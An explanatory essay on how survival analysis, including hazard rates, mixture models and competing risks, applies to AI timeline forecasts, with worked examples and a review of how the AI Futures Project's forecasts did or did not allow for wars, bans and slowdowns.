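# Interruptions in AI timeline models: yearly risks, delays and the chance of no arrival

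## Timeline forecasts as probability distributions

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, which forecasters define in different ways. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, quotes two typical milestones: AI that could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters may extrapolate trends, survey researchers, or build explicit mathematical models. Most assign probabilities to a range of dates because nobody has enough evidence to name a single date.

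A timeline model usually describes technical progress, which wars, bans, pandemics or a collapse in the supply of chips could halt temporarily or permanently. How a modeller treats these interruptions, including whether to ignore them, can move a forecast's median by years and determine whether the forecast has a 90th percentile at all. These effects can be worked out using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse or a machine's breakdown.

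### The basic quantities

The arrival time, T, is the number of years from now until the milestone is reached, or infinity if it never is. A forecast is a probability distribution over T.

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures, and the milestone arrives within ten years in 40 of them. The cumulative probability F(t) is the chance that arrival has happened by time t, so here F(10) = 40%. The survival probability S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the chance that the world is still waiting, so S(10) = 60%. (The name is a leftover from medicine. What "survives" is the state of not yet having reached the milestone. A high S means slow AI, and has nothing to do with whether people survive.)

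Now suppose 6 of the 60 remaining futures reach the milestone during the eleventh year. The hazard rate, the chance per year of arrival given that it has not happened yet, is then about 6/60, or 10%. Today's probability of arrival in that year is only 6%. The hazard is higher because its denominator excludes the 40 futures that reached the milestone earlier.

The median is the time by which AI has arrived in half the futures. If it has arrived in 46 of the 100 before the twelfth year and arrives in four more during that year, the median is 12 years. The 90th percentile is the time by which it has arrived in 90 of them, which could easily be 40 years. Forecasters mostly quote percentiles rather than the mean. Medical statisticians do the same, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) attributes to the large skew in most survival data, with many early events and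 a few very late ones.

Strictly, the hazard is an instantaneous rate. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (Vila, Nakano and Dorea, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is the probability that T falls in a short interval starting at t, given that it has not fallen earlier, divided by the length of the interval, as that length shrinks to zero. For a smooth distribution, this limit is h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f is the probability density. If H(t) is the total hazard accumulated from now until t, then S(t) = exp(−H(t)). As Clark and colleagues point out, S and h each determine the other, so a modeller can work with whichever is easier, which for interruptions is often the hazard.

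### A constant yearly rate

The simplest forecast has the same hazard every year. Take 30%. A modeller who checks for arrival once a year gets a survival probability of 0.70 after the first year. Checking monthly, at 2.5% a month, gives 0.975 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 0.738. With n checks a year the figure is (1 − 0.3/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−0.3) = 0.741 as n grows. Over t years the same argument gives

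S(t) = exp(−0.3t),

an exponential curve. A *rate* of 30% a year therefore means a 25.9% chance of arrival within the first year, which can trip up a reader who tries to reproduce a forecaster's numbers by hand. At low rates the difference hardly matters: 3% a year gives 2.96%.

An exponential curve has a half-life equal to ln 2 divided by the rate, or 2.3 years here. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same curve to the chance that an AI agent completes a task of a given length, and explains that the half-life is the median remaining wait from *any* starting point. This is a strong assumption for a timeline forecast, because it means that after ten years without the milestone, the forecaster would expect to wait just as much longer as at the start.

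A constant yearly rate is also too rigid, because it fixes the 90th percentile at 3.3 times the median (ln 10 divided by ln 2). A forecaster with a median of six years must then have a 90th percentile of about twenty, but many people who think AI could well come soon also think it could take half a century.

### The worked baseline

The way out is to be unsure about the rate. Suppose the forecaster gives even odds to two possibilities: a fast world, in which the milestone has a 30% yearly arrival rate, and a slow world, in which the rate is 3%. (One might think of the fast world as one where current methods suffice and the slow world as one where some important idea is missing.) The survival curve is the average of two exponentials:

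S(t) = 0.5 exp(−0.3t) + 0.5 exp(−0.03t).

This is the worked baseline. Its median is 6.0 years and its 90th percentile is 53.6, nearly nine times as long.

| Years from now | Cumulative probability F(t) | Survival S(t) | Overall hazard, per year | Chance of being in the fast world, if still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 16.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 54.2% | 8.6% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 60.5% | 39.5% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
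| 20 | 72.4% | 27.6% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 3.0% | under 0.1% |

The baseline is an illustration, not a prediction. It is useful because readers can check its arithmetic on a pocket calculator. Its rates are round numbers that put much of the probability in the early years and leave a long tail, roughly like the published forecasts that Forethought collects. Several of those forecasts peak some years out, though, while the baseline's density is highest today and falls from there, as it must for any mixture of constant rates.

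The forecaster has to average the survival curves, and can average the rates in a given year only across the futures in which arrival has not yet happened. Averaging the two rates once and applying 16.5% every year gives a median of 4.2 years and a 90th percentile of 14.0 years, which makes the 90th percentile almost forty years too early.

### Why the overall hazard falls

The overall hazard drops from 16.5% to 3% even though neither world's own rate ever changes. What changes is the mix. Fast worlds tend to reach the milestone early and leave the pool, so the longer the wait has lasted, the more likely it is that the world is a slow one. If w(t) is the chance of being in the fast world given no arrival by t (the last column of the table), then

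h(t) = 0.30 w(t) + 0.03 (1 − w(t)).

At ten years w is 6.3%, and the formula gives 4.7%.

Demographers know this effect well. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) describe a population in which 80% of members have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest a constant hazard of 0.01. The overall hazard starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01. They apply the same reasoning to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. Each ex-prisoner may be slowly reforming, but the same decline would appear if every individual's risk were constant, with some reformed at the outset and others never reforming.

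In a classic study, the statistician Frank Proschan examined the intervals between failures on a group of aircraft. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) recounts that an exponential distribution fitted each plane acceptably on its own, but the pooled data showed a decreasing failure rate, and a test rejected the hypothesis that all the planes shared one rate (p = 0.007). The pooled rate fell because the planes had different failure rates, not because they were becoming more reliable.

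*Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation* shows that when individual infection rates are constant, the average rate among people not yet infected falls at a speed equal to the variance of their rates. The same formula gives the speed of the hazard's decline here. In the worked baseline, the variance at the start is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.27², or about 0.018, so the hazard initially falls by 1.8 percentage points a year. By year ten, when the forecaster is fairly sure of being in the slow world, the decline has slowed to 0.4 points a year. If no disagreement about the rates remained, the hazard would stay constant.

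With planes or prisoners, the mixture is a real population, but with AI there is only one world, and the fifty-fifty split describes the forecaster's ignorance. The mathematics is the same, but the hazard now falls because the forecaster learns. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains in Bayesian terms that each year without the event is evidence against the higher rates. In the worked baseline, ten years of waiting lengthens the median *remaining* wait from 6.0 years to 20.9, although the milestone is just as hard to reach as before. An early timeline model from Open Philanthropy included this kind of learning by putting weights on several candidate distributions and revising them in light of the failure so far to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI).

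A falling hazard in a forecast does not show that the forecaster expects progress to slow down. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a version of this for curves of agents' success against task length. A pooled curve with a falling hazard is compatible with constant, falling or even rising hazards within the individual tasks. Finding out which is true requires data on those tasks or, for a timeline forecast, asking the forecaster which scenarios it averages over.

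The hazard in the two-world baseline never drops below 3% a year, so its far tail is an ordinary exponential with a half-life of 23 years, and the median remaining wait never exceeds that. Ord considers a forecaster who spreads belief evenly over all constant rates from zero up to some maximum. The hazard then keeps falling, roughly as 1/t, and after a long enough wait the median remaining wait is about as long as the wait so far. The difference arises entirely because Ord's forecaster allows rates arbitrarily close to zero.

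### Interruptions, permanent and temporary

Neither world has so far included an interruption, which is an event outside the technical model that stops or slows progress towards the milestone. After a permanent derailment, the milestone is never reached, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover, or because governments impose a ban that holds forever. After a temporary interruption, such as a war that destroys chip factories that are later rebuilt, progress resumes. The type of event does not determine whether the interruption is permanent, since a ban may last five years or forever.

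A temporary halt and a risk of permanent derailment can give the same probability of arrival by any single date. Suppose a five-year halt starts today and the worked baseline resumes unchanged afterwards. The probability of arrival within ten years drops from 60.5% to 45.8%, the baseline's five-year figure. A 24.2% chance of permanent derailment, settled today, also lowers the ten-year probability to 45.8%. By year thirty, however, the probability is 76.4% with the halt and 60.3% with the possible derailment. The halt delays the 90th percentile by five years, to year 58.6. With the possible derailment, there is no 90th percentile because the cumulative probability never exceeds 75.8%.

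A modeller can include interruptions in a forecast in four main ways. The first is to add a yearly risk of permanent derailment, which applies until either derailment or arrival happens. The second is to treat interruptions as temporary and add a random delay, either as a single addition to the baseline arrival time or through a stop-start model in which progress halts during each interruption and then resumes. The third is to use a mixture model, which assigns a fixed probability to the milestone never arriving and gives the remaining probability an ordinary arrival distribution. The fourth is to state probabilities only up to a forecast horizon, without dividing the remainder between "later" and "never".

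### When a percentile does not exist

The never share is the probability that the milestone is never reached. If it is above zero, F(t) levels off below 100%. Statisticians call such a distribution improper or defective. Vila and colleagues note that it becomes proper if infinity is counted as a possible value of T.

The never share can be treated as an additional world whose arrival rate is zero. Vaupel and Yashin describe a "mover-stayer" model of this kind, in which part of the population is immune to the event. The overall hazard falls to zero because eventually only the immune remain. For the never share to be above zero, the hazard must fall fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. If that sum is H, the never share is exp(−H), so a total of 1.61 leaves a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives. Any constant positive hazard, however small, adds up to infinity and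 makes arrival certain in the long run.

The mean arrival time is infinite as soon as there is any never share, even 1%, because an average that includes infinity with positive weight is infinite. (The converse fails. Ord's forecaster with evenly spread rates expects arrival with certainty and still has an infinite mean, because the tail is so heavy.)

Unlike the mean, a percentile can be finite even when there is some chance of no arrival. It is finite if the cumulative probability reaches that level at some date. With a 20% chance of no arrival, the cumulative probability never exceeds 80%, so the median is finite but the 90th percentile is not. With a 60% chance, the median is not finite either. Ord remarks in a footnote that a nonzero chance of lasting forever makes both the mean and the median infinite. This is right for the mean, but the median is infinite only when that chance is at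 least one half.

People often get a 90th percentile for such a forecast anyway, by computing it only over the futures in which the milestone arrives. If the worked baseline describes those futures and the never share is 20%, their median is still 6.0 years and their 90th percentile is still 53.6 years. Over all futures, the median is 11.2 years and there is no 90th percentile. A modeller who drops simulation runs without an arrival before taking percentiles gets the figures for arriving futures only, perhaps without noticing.

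## Checking what the baseline forecast already assumes

Anyone who wants to add interruptions to a published forecast first has to find out which ones it already includes. Suppose a forecaster starts from the worked baseline, which contains no interruptions, and allows for wars and bans with a 20% never share. This moves the median from 6.0 years to 11.2, and the forecaster publishes only the new median. A reader who misses the allowance and cuts the probabilities by another 20% gets a cumulative probability that never exceeds 64% and a median of 27.6 years. A reader who makes the opposite mistake, assuming that a median of 6.0 years includes the allowance when it does not, expects AI about five years too early.

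It can be hard to tell whether a published forecast already allows for interruptions. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, its detailed April 2025 scenario of AI progress, publishes its models, its parameters and many of the reasons for its adjustments. But it did not settle until August 2026 whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down.

### The April 2025 forecasts

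*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanies the scenario, estimates when a leading AI company would develop a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe (its examples are a solar flare, pandemic and nuclear war), no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant supply chain disruption.

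The forecasters used two models. The time-horizon model extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The benchmarks-and-gaps model estimates when AI will master a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time to get from there to real work at an AI company. An "all-things-considered" forecast combines the models with "other possible influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets; some intervals have an upper end of "after 2050".

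| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2030 (2026–after 2050) |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 (2025–2033) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2028 (2026–2040) |
| Three forecasters from the firm FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026–after 2050) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

It is unclear whether the condition covers the last column. The condition excludes war, government restrictions and a disrupted chip supply, which are the obvious ways for geopolitics to delay AI. The last column may be meant to cover only milder influences, such as tariffs that make chips more expensive. Or perhaps the condition applies only to the models, and the last column is meant to cover everything.

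Lifland's adjusted median is two to three years later than his models' medians, but his explanation for the gap doesn't mention wars or bans. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, he recalls that he chose 2030 because the model might be confused, use a poor framework or miss some factors, and because other methods mostly pointed to later dates. The missing factors could include a war, but he doesn't name any. Jurkovic probably didn't make a large allowance for wars and bans either, since his adjusted 90th percentile, 2040, lies between those of his two models, roughly where a blend of the two would put it.

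In May 2025 Lifland corrected several weaknesses in the models, including their treatment of diminishing returns to research, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. This was close to his earlier adjusted median, which already included about two extra years to allow for model errors. Adding those two years to the corrected model would count the corrected errors twice.

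The *AI 2027* scenario is a poor guide to interruptions, because an author who always chooses the most likely next step leaves out rare events. Lifland illustrates this in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* with a 3% chance each month that something extreme happens. Over two years, the chance of at least one such event is 52%, yet a story that follows the most likely outcome every month contains none. He thinks *AI 2027* probably included too few such events.

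### Slowdowns inside the model

A model that excludes catastrophes and bans can still include slowdowns. Lifland and Jurkovic halve the growth rate of computing power ("compute") from 2029, because they doubt that investment can keep growing as fast if no superhuman coder has arrived by then. From about 2028 they also halve the contribution of human researchers, since AI companies will find it harder to keep expanding their research staff. Every simulation run that lasts long enough slows down on this schedule, whereas a war would occur in only some runs.

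A scheduled slowdown can cause as long a delay as an interruption. In the model, half of AI progress in 2024 comes from compute and half from better algorithms. On those figures, halving the growth of compute cuts the overall pace to 75%, if nothing else changes. A run with four years of work left at the start of 2029 then takes five years and four months to finish, so the slowdown delays it as much as a complete halt of 16 months would.

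The calculation for researchers is more complicated because AI does some of the work by then. Suppose people and AI together drive progress at twice the human-only pace. Halving the human contribution reduces the pace to 1.0 if AI multiplies human work, and to 1.5 if AI adds to it. Lifland and Jurkovic take the geometric mean of the two, here 1.22.

An interruption is most likely to overlap with the baseline forecast when it has the same cause as a scheduled slowdown. For example, the model already has investment growing more slowly from 2029, so a reader who fears a collapse in AI investment would add only the loss beyond that slowdown. The schedule includes no slowdown for a pandemic, so a reader can add its full effect.

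The timing of a slowdown also matters, because slower growth in 2029 cannot delay a run in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. When Lifland revised the growth schedules for staff and compute in May 2025, the time-horizon model's median did not change. The benchmarks-and-gaps model's median became about four months later with the staff revision and about two months later with the compute revision, presumably because more of its runs had not yet reached a superhuman coder when growth slowed.

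The project's later work also includes slowdowns of this kind, without assuming a war or a ban. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's final stretch, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, before accounting for any speedup from AI doing research.

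### Adjustments for a model's own errors

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI able to replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The model includes limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, which slow the growth of its inputs. With typical parameters, it forecasts the superhuman coder about five years later than the old time-horizon model did. Lower projections for compute and staff account for roughly one of those years.

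With Lifland's parameters, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He moved the median to mid 2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, mainly because of unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and the possibility that a shortage of training data would slow progress more than the model accounts for.

This adjustment adds about a year and a half to the median and 23 years to the 90th percentile, whereas a fixed delay would have moved every percentile by the same amount. A small chance of a very long interruption would also stretch the tail far more than it moved the median, so a reader cannot infer what an adjustment is for from its shape.

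The direction of a forecaster's adjustment can sometimes help show the reason for it. In January 2026, Lifland also had a forecast for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). He set his median for TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model's because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Wars and bans that delay the Automated Coder would normally delay TED-AI as well, so if interruptions had been his main concern, he should have moved both medians in the same direction.

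Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, kept the model's median in December but widened both tails, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. If he was forecasting actual events, the 6% already includes the chance that wars or bans prevent AGI, as well as the chance that technical obstacles do. If he assumed no interruptions, it includes only technical obstacles. A reader might think interruptions will prevent AGI by 2050 in a tenth of the futures that would otherwise have it. If the 6% covers only technical obstacles, that reader's chance of no AGI by 2050 should be 1 − 0.94 × 0.9, or 15.4%. If the 6% already includes interruptions, it should stay at 6%, because raising it to 15.4% would count them twice.

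### What the forecasts were conditional on

In its January clarification, the AI Futures Project defined its all-things-considered forecasts as forecasts of "what will happen in the world", which favours the broader interpretation. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. The reasons it lists are technical, such as a faster trend in METR's measurements and Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the task length an Automated Coder must handle.

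In August, the AI Futures Project admitted in an appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it had not been very clear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. Its supplementary materials had implied that they did, but in practice the forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite. From then on, all the project's forecasts would be conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which it considered more informative than trying to estimate how likely various slowdowns were.

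This arrangement is better for someone who plans to model interruptions separately. The admission also means that a reader who trusted the January definition and added nothing for a government slowdown would have left that risk out entirely when using at least some of the authors' forecasts.

The August forecasts show how wide a distribution can be with slowdowns excluded:

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
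|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's forecast assumes the fastest technically feasible progress, yet its 90th percentile is four decades after its median. A long tail is therefore not evidence that a forecaster has allowed for interruptions. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2085 in December, but the condition, the evidence and the model all changed between the two forecasts, so the difference doesn't show the effect of the new condition alone.

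Adjustments by judgment continued under the new condition. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he found these figures too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%. The considerations he lists concern research ability, AI alignment, out-of-date inputs and "unknown unknowns", and some of them point towards earlier arrival, so the cut of roughly ten percentage points is not clearly an allowance for wars and bans.

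In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is the kind of slowdown their forecast assumes will not happen.

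The condition has thus changed several times, and its wording matters for anyone adding interruptions:

| Forecast | Deliberate slowdown | Catastrophe or supply failure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, models | Excluded | Excluded |
| April 2025, all things considered | Unclear | Unclear |
| December 2025 to April 2026, all things considered | Included by the January definition, but not by every author | Included by the January definition, but practice unclear |
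| August 2026 | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| November 2026 | Excluded if substantial | Not mentioned |

Read literally, the November condition excludes deliberate slowdowns of AI, but not a pandemic or a war that destroys chip factories. This hardly matters for a forecast about 2027, because a catastrophe risk of 1% a year is still only about 1% over one year. Over thirty years it grows to 26%, so the same vagueness would be a serious problem in a forecast for the 2050s.

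Unstated conditions can also make two forecasters appear to disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, whereas the AI Futures Project calls it "likely". He also notes that timelines lengthen if companies or governments pace or pause development. Suppose "likely" means 55% without a deliberate slowdown, and a reader sees a 15% chance of a slowdown that pushes the milestone past 2027. The unconditional probability is then 0.55 × 0.85, or about 47%. Mowshowitz may well disagree with the project about the technology, but a reader can't infer that from the two headline figures alone. A pause would also leave the forecast's condition unmet, so missing the 2027 date would not show that the forecast was wrong.

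### Interruptions in the fitted trend

Past interruptions may already have slowed the historical trend that a model extends. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time people need, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic report that it doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024 onward. Their median estimate of the doubling time is 4.5 months. The seven-month figure already includes any time lost to the COVID-19 pandemic and the chip shortage that came with it, while the period from 2024 began after both.

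Suppose such events stopped progress for six of the 72 months from which a modeller estimates a seven-month doubling time. The doublings then took 66 months of progress, so the uninterrupted doubling time is 6.4 months. At the fitted seven-month rate, ten more doublings take 70 months. Using the uninterrupted rate and adding halts as frequent as before gives the same total, with 64 months of progress and six of halts. Adding halts to the fitted rate counts them twice and gives 76 months.

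A trend reflects only the kinds of events that occurred while it was being measured. Neither a nuclear war nor a worldwide ban on AI development happened between 2019 and 2025, so a modeller who worries about these has to add the full risk of each to a forecast based on those years.

In the August update, Halstead applies this reasoning to a technical obstacle. The update's forecast extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. He argues that weaknesses in AI systems' reasoning and alignment should already be "priced into the uplift trend", because they have been holding uplift down. He adds that the trend could still slow if reasoning and alignment improve less quickly than technical skill and become the bottleneck. Chip export controls might work in the same way, since a trend that includes their past effect would not include the effect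 of tightening them every year.

Forecasters sometimes replace a historical trend with their own judgment. Another method in the August update extrapolates AI company revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project uses median growth rates of only five to seven times a year because it expects growth to slow soon. Someone who assumed that the model continued the historical trend, and lowered the forecast to account for a cooling market, would count the slowdown twice.

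### A checklist

1. **The stated condition.** List the events that it excludes. Their risk can be added in full, unless the fitted trend already reflects some of it. If the condition does not mention an event, compute the result with and without it.
2. **Inputs that already slow.** Note the year in which each slowdown starts and its cause. For an interruption with the same cause, add only the further loss.
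3. **Adjustments by judgment.** Look for the forecaster's reasons, and count as an allowance for interruptions only what the forecaster attributes to them. If no reasons are available, start from the unadjusted model.
4. **The fitted trend.** Check which years it covers and what happened in them. Either remove past interruptions from the trend and model them explicitly, or leave them in and add only events that are new, larger or more frequent.

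## A yearly risk of permanent derailment

When a baseline forecast leaves interruptions out, the simplest way to add them is a constant yearly risk that something ends progress for good. Suppose the risk is 2% a year, a round figure that could come from historical frequencies or expert judgment. This risk matters only in the years before AI arrives, since a war in year 25 can't stop AI that arrived in year 4. In most futures AI arrives well before year 30, so multiplying the thirty-year forecast by 55%, the chance of getting through all thirty years without a derailing event, gives a result that is far too low.

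### A race between two clocks

Let T be the time when AI would arrive in a world without interruptions, and D the time when a derailing event happens. AI arrives at T if T comes before D, and never arrives if D comes first. Anything that happens after T makes no difference to the arrival date.

The second clock has a constant hazard λ, so the chance that it is still silent at time u is exp(−λu). Assume for now that the clocks run independently. For AI to arrive in the short interval between u and u + du, the baseline arrival time has to fall in that interval, which has probability f(u)du, and the derailment clock must not have rung yet. Multiplying the two probabilities and adding up all the intervals from now until t gives

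F_λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−λu) f(u) du.

The formula discounts each possible arrival by the risk up to the arrival date, but not by the risk between that date and t. When λ = 0, it reduces to the baseline F(t).

As t grows without limit, the integral approaches the average of exp(−λT) over all baseline arrival times, which is the chance that AI ever arrives. With a 2% yearly risk, AI has a 96% chance of arriving if its baseline arrival is in year 2, 67% if it is in year 20, and 37% if it is in year 50.

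The forecaster has to average these chances rather than calculate one chance from the average arrival time. The mean arrival time in the worked baseline is 18.3 years, and exp(−0.02 × 18.3) is 69.3%, whereas the correct chance of ever arriving is 76.9%. Using the mean always gives too low a chance because the curve exp(−λT) flattens out as T grows, so moving an arrival from year 18 to year 36 lowers the chance by less than moving it from year 18 to today raises it. Using the median of 6.0 years gives 88.7%, which is too high.

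In a world with a constant arrival rate r, the integral has a simple solution. The chance that AI ever arrives is r/(r + λ), and the curve approaches this limit at the combined rate r + λ. The fast world therefore has a 0.30/0.32 = 93.75% chance of reaching the milestone, and the slow world has a 0.03/0.05 = 60% chance. Averaging the two worlds gives

F_λ(t) = 0.469 (1 − exp(−0.32t)) + 0.3 (1 − exp(−0.05t)).

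| Years from now | Baseline, no derailment | AI has arrived | Derailment came first | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 6.9% | 49.0% |
| 10 | 60.5% | 56.8% | 10.9% | 32.4% |
| 20 | 72.4% | 65.8% | 15.8% | 18.5% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 70.2% | 18.7% | 11.2% |
| 50 | 88.8% | 74.4% | 21.5% | 4.1% |
| Eventually | 100% | 76.9% | 23.1% | 0% |

With a 2% yearly risk of permanent derailment, the chance that AI never arrives is 23.1%. The median arrival moves only from 6.0 years to 6.7, because half of the baseline's arrivals come within six years and the risk has little time to have an effect. Later percentiles change much more. The 75th moves from year 23 to year 55, and there is no longer a 90th, because AI arrives in fewer than 90% of cases. Twenty of the 23 percentage points of no arrival come from the slow world, where AI is exposed to the risk for decades.

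### Why the remaining arrivals come earlier

Among the futures in which AI arrives, the median arrival time falls from 6.0 years to 3.8. Derailment removes late arrivals much more often than early ones, so the arrivals that remain are earlier on average, even though the risk doesn't speed up AI.

The selection works in two ways. The fast world makes up half of all futures but 61% of those in which AI arrives, because AI is more likely to arrive there before derailment. Within the slow world, the arrivals that happen before derailment tend to be early ones, with a median of 13.9 years, compared with 23.1 years in the slow world with no risk of derailment.

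Dropping the simulation runs without an arrival would give the 3.8 years, and anyone who compared it with the baseline's 6.0 would conclude that adding a risk of collapse speeds AI up by two years. The figure for all futures is 6.7 years, and that is the one to compare. (With a never share that is fixed at the outset, by contrast, the median of the arriving futures would stay at 6.0.)

### A risk that changes over time

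Few people think the risk of derailment is the same every year. It might rise as AI becomes a bigger political issue, or fall once chip factories are spread over more countries. To allow for this, the formula only needs the total risk accumulated between now and u in place of λu in the exponent. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* gives the general version, with an accumulated hazard for each kind of event.

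The never share depends heavily on when the risk occurs. Suppose the risk is 2% a year for one decade and zero at all other times. The never share is 10.9% if that decade starts today, 6.0% if it starts in ten years and 4.3% if it starts in twenty. It falls because AI is more likely to have arrived before a later decade begins.

If the forecaster is also unsure how large the risk is, the never share depends on whether the risk is related to the speed of AI progress. Suppose the forecaster gives even odds to a yearly risk of 0.5% and one of 3.5%. If the risk is unrelated to whether the world is fast or slow, the never share is 20.1%. If the fast world always has the higher risk, perhaps because rapid progress provokes wars and bans, the never share is only 12.4%, because the higher risk then applies for fewer years. If the slow world always has the higher risk, the never share is 27.7%. Today's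 average risk is 2% in all three cases. A modeller who expects such a link should apply the formula to each world separately, using that world's risk, and then average the results.

### Competing risks

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a patient may die before their disease comes back. They call such events competing risks. An event's cumulative incidence is the probability that it has happened by time t, with no other event before it. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) gives the general formula. At each moment, the probability that no event has happened yet is multiplied by the hazard of the event in question, and the results are added up until t.

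The two-clock formula is a special case. The probability that neither event has happened by time u is the baseline survival S(u) multiplied by exp(−λu). Multiplying this probability by the hazard of arrival, f(u)/S(u), cancels S(u) and leaves exp(−λu)f(u).

Another way to picture this uses no hidden clocks. Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, generate artificial patients in two steps. They first draw the time of the next event from the sum of all the hazards, then draw its type in proportion to the hazards at that time. In the worked baseline, the derailment hazard stays at 2% a year while the arrival hazard falls. The total hazard today is 18.5% a year, so an event today would have an 11% probability of being a derailment. If nothing has happened by year ten, the arrival hazard has fallen to 4.7% and that probability is 30%. If nothing has happened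 by year thirty, it is 40%.

The probability that AI arrives depends on both the yearly chance of arrival and the yearly risk of derailment. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) makes the same point about cancer patients who may die of something else. A forecaster's probability of AI by 2050 may drop because the forecaster has become more pessimistic about the technology or more worried about war, and readers can't tell which from that probability alone.

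Allignol and colleagues warn that a treatment can make an event more likely in the long run even while reducing its hazard, if it reduces the competing hazard more. If an international agreement halved the arrival rate in both worlds and cut the derailment risk from 2% to 0.5% a year, the chance of AI within ten years would drop from 56.8% to 44.9%, but the chance that it ever arrives would rise from 76.9% to 85.9%.

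*Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) notes that the limit of an event's cumulative incidence is the probability that this event happens rather than a competing one. If derailment is the only way for AI not to arrive, the probability that AI never arrives is 100% minus the limit for AI's arrival.

*Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption that the clocks are independent untestable, because when a patient dies of a relapse, nobody can observe when something else would have killed them. Likewise, nobody in a world that has derailed would find out when AI would have arrived. More data doesn't help, so the modeller must either argue for the assumption or try several kinds of dependence, as above.

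A related problem is that the baseline describes a world without interruptions, which nobody has observed. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025) explains that a statistician can correctly estimate one event's hazard by treating patients who suffer a competing event as if they had left the study. But this doesn't show what would happen if someone abolished the competing event. If fear of war drives a good deal of AI spending, for example, the arrival rate would be lower in a world without that fear than in ours. A forecaster can still use the actual world's arrival rate in the formula, but it isn't a forecast for a peaceful world.

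### The fixed-date shortcut

The tempting calculation from the beginning multiplies F(t) by exp(−λt), the chance of no derailing event before t. It requires no integral, and it is easy to mistake for the right answer because both contain an exponential. This is how it compares on the worked baseline:

| Years from now | Correct probability of arrival | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.0% | 41.4% |
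| 10 | 56.8% | 49.5% |
| 20 | 65.8% | 48.6% |
| 30 | 70.2% | 43.7% |
| 50 | 74.4% | 32.7% |

The shortcut's probability peaks at 50.2% around year 13 and then falls. A cumulative probability can't fall over time, because AI that has arrived by year 20 has also arrived by year 30. Any forecast with such a fall contains a mistake, and this shortcut is a likely cause.

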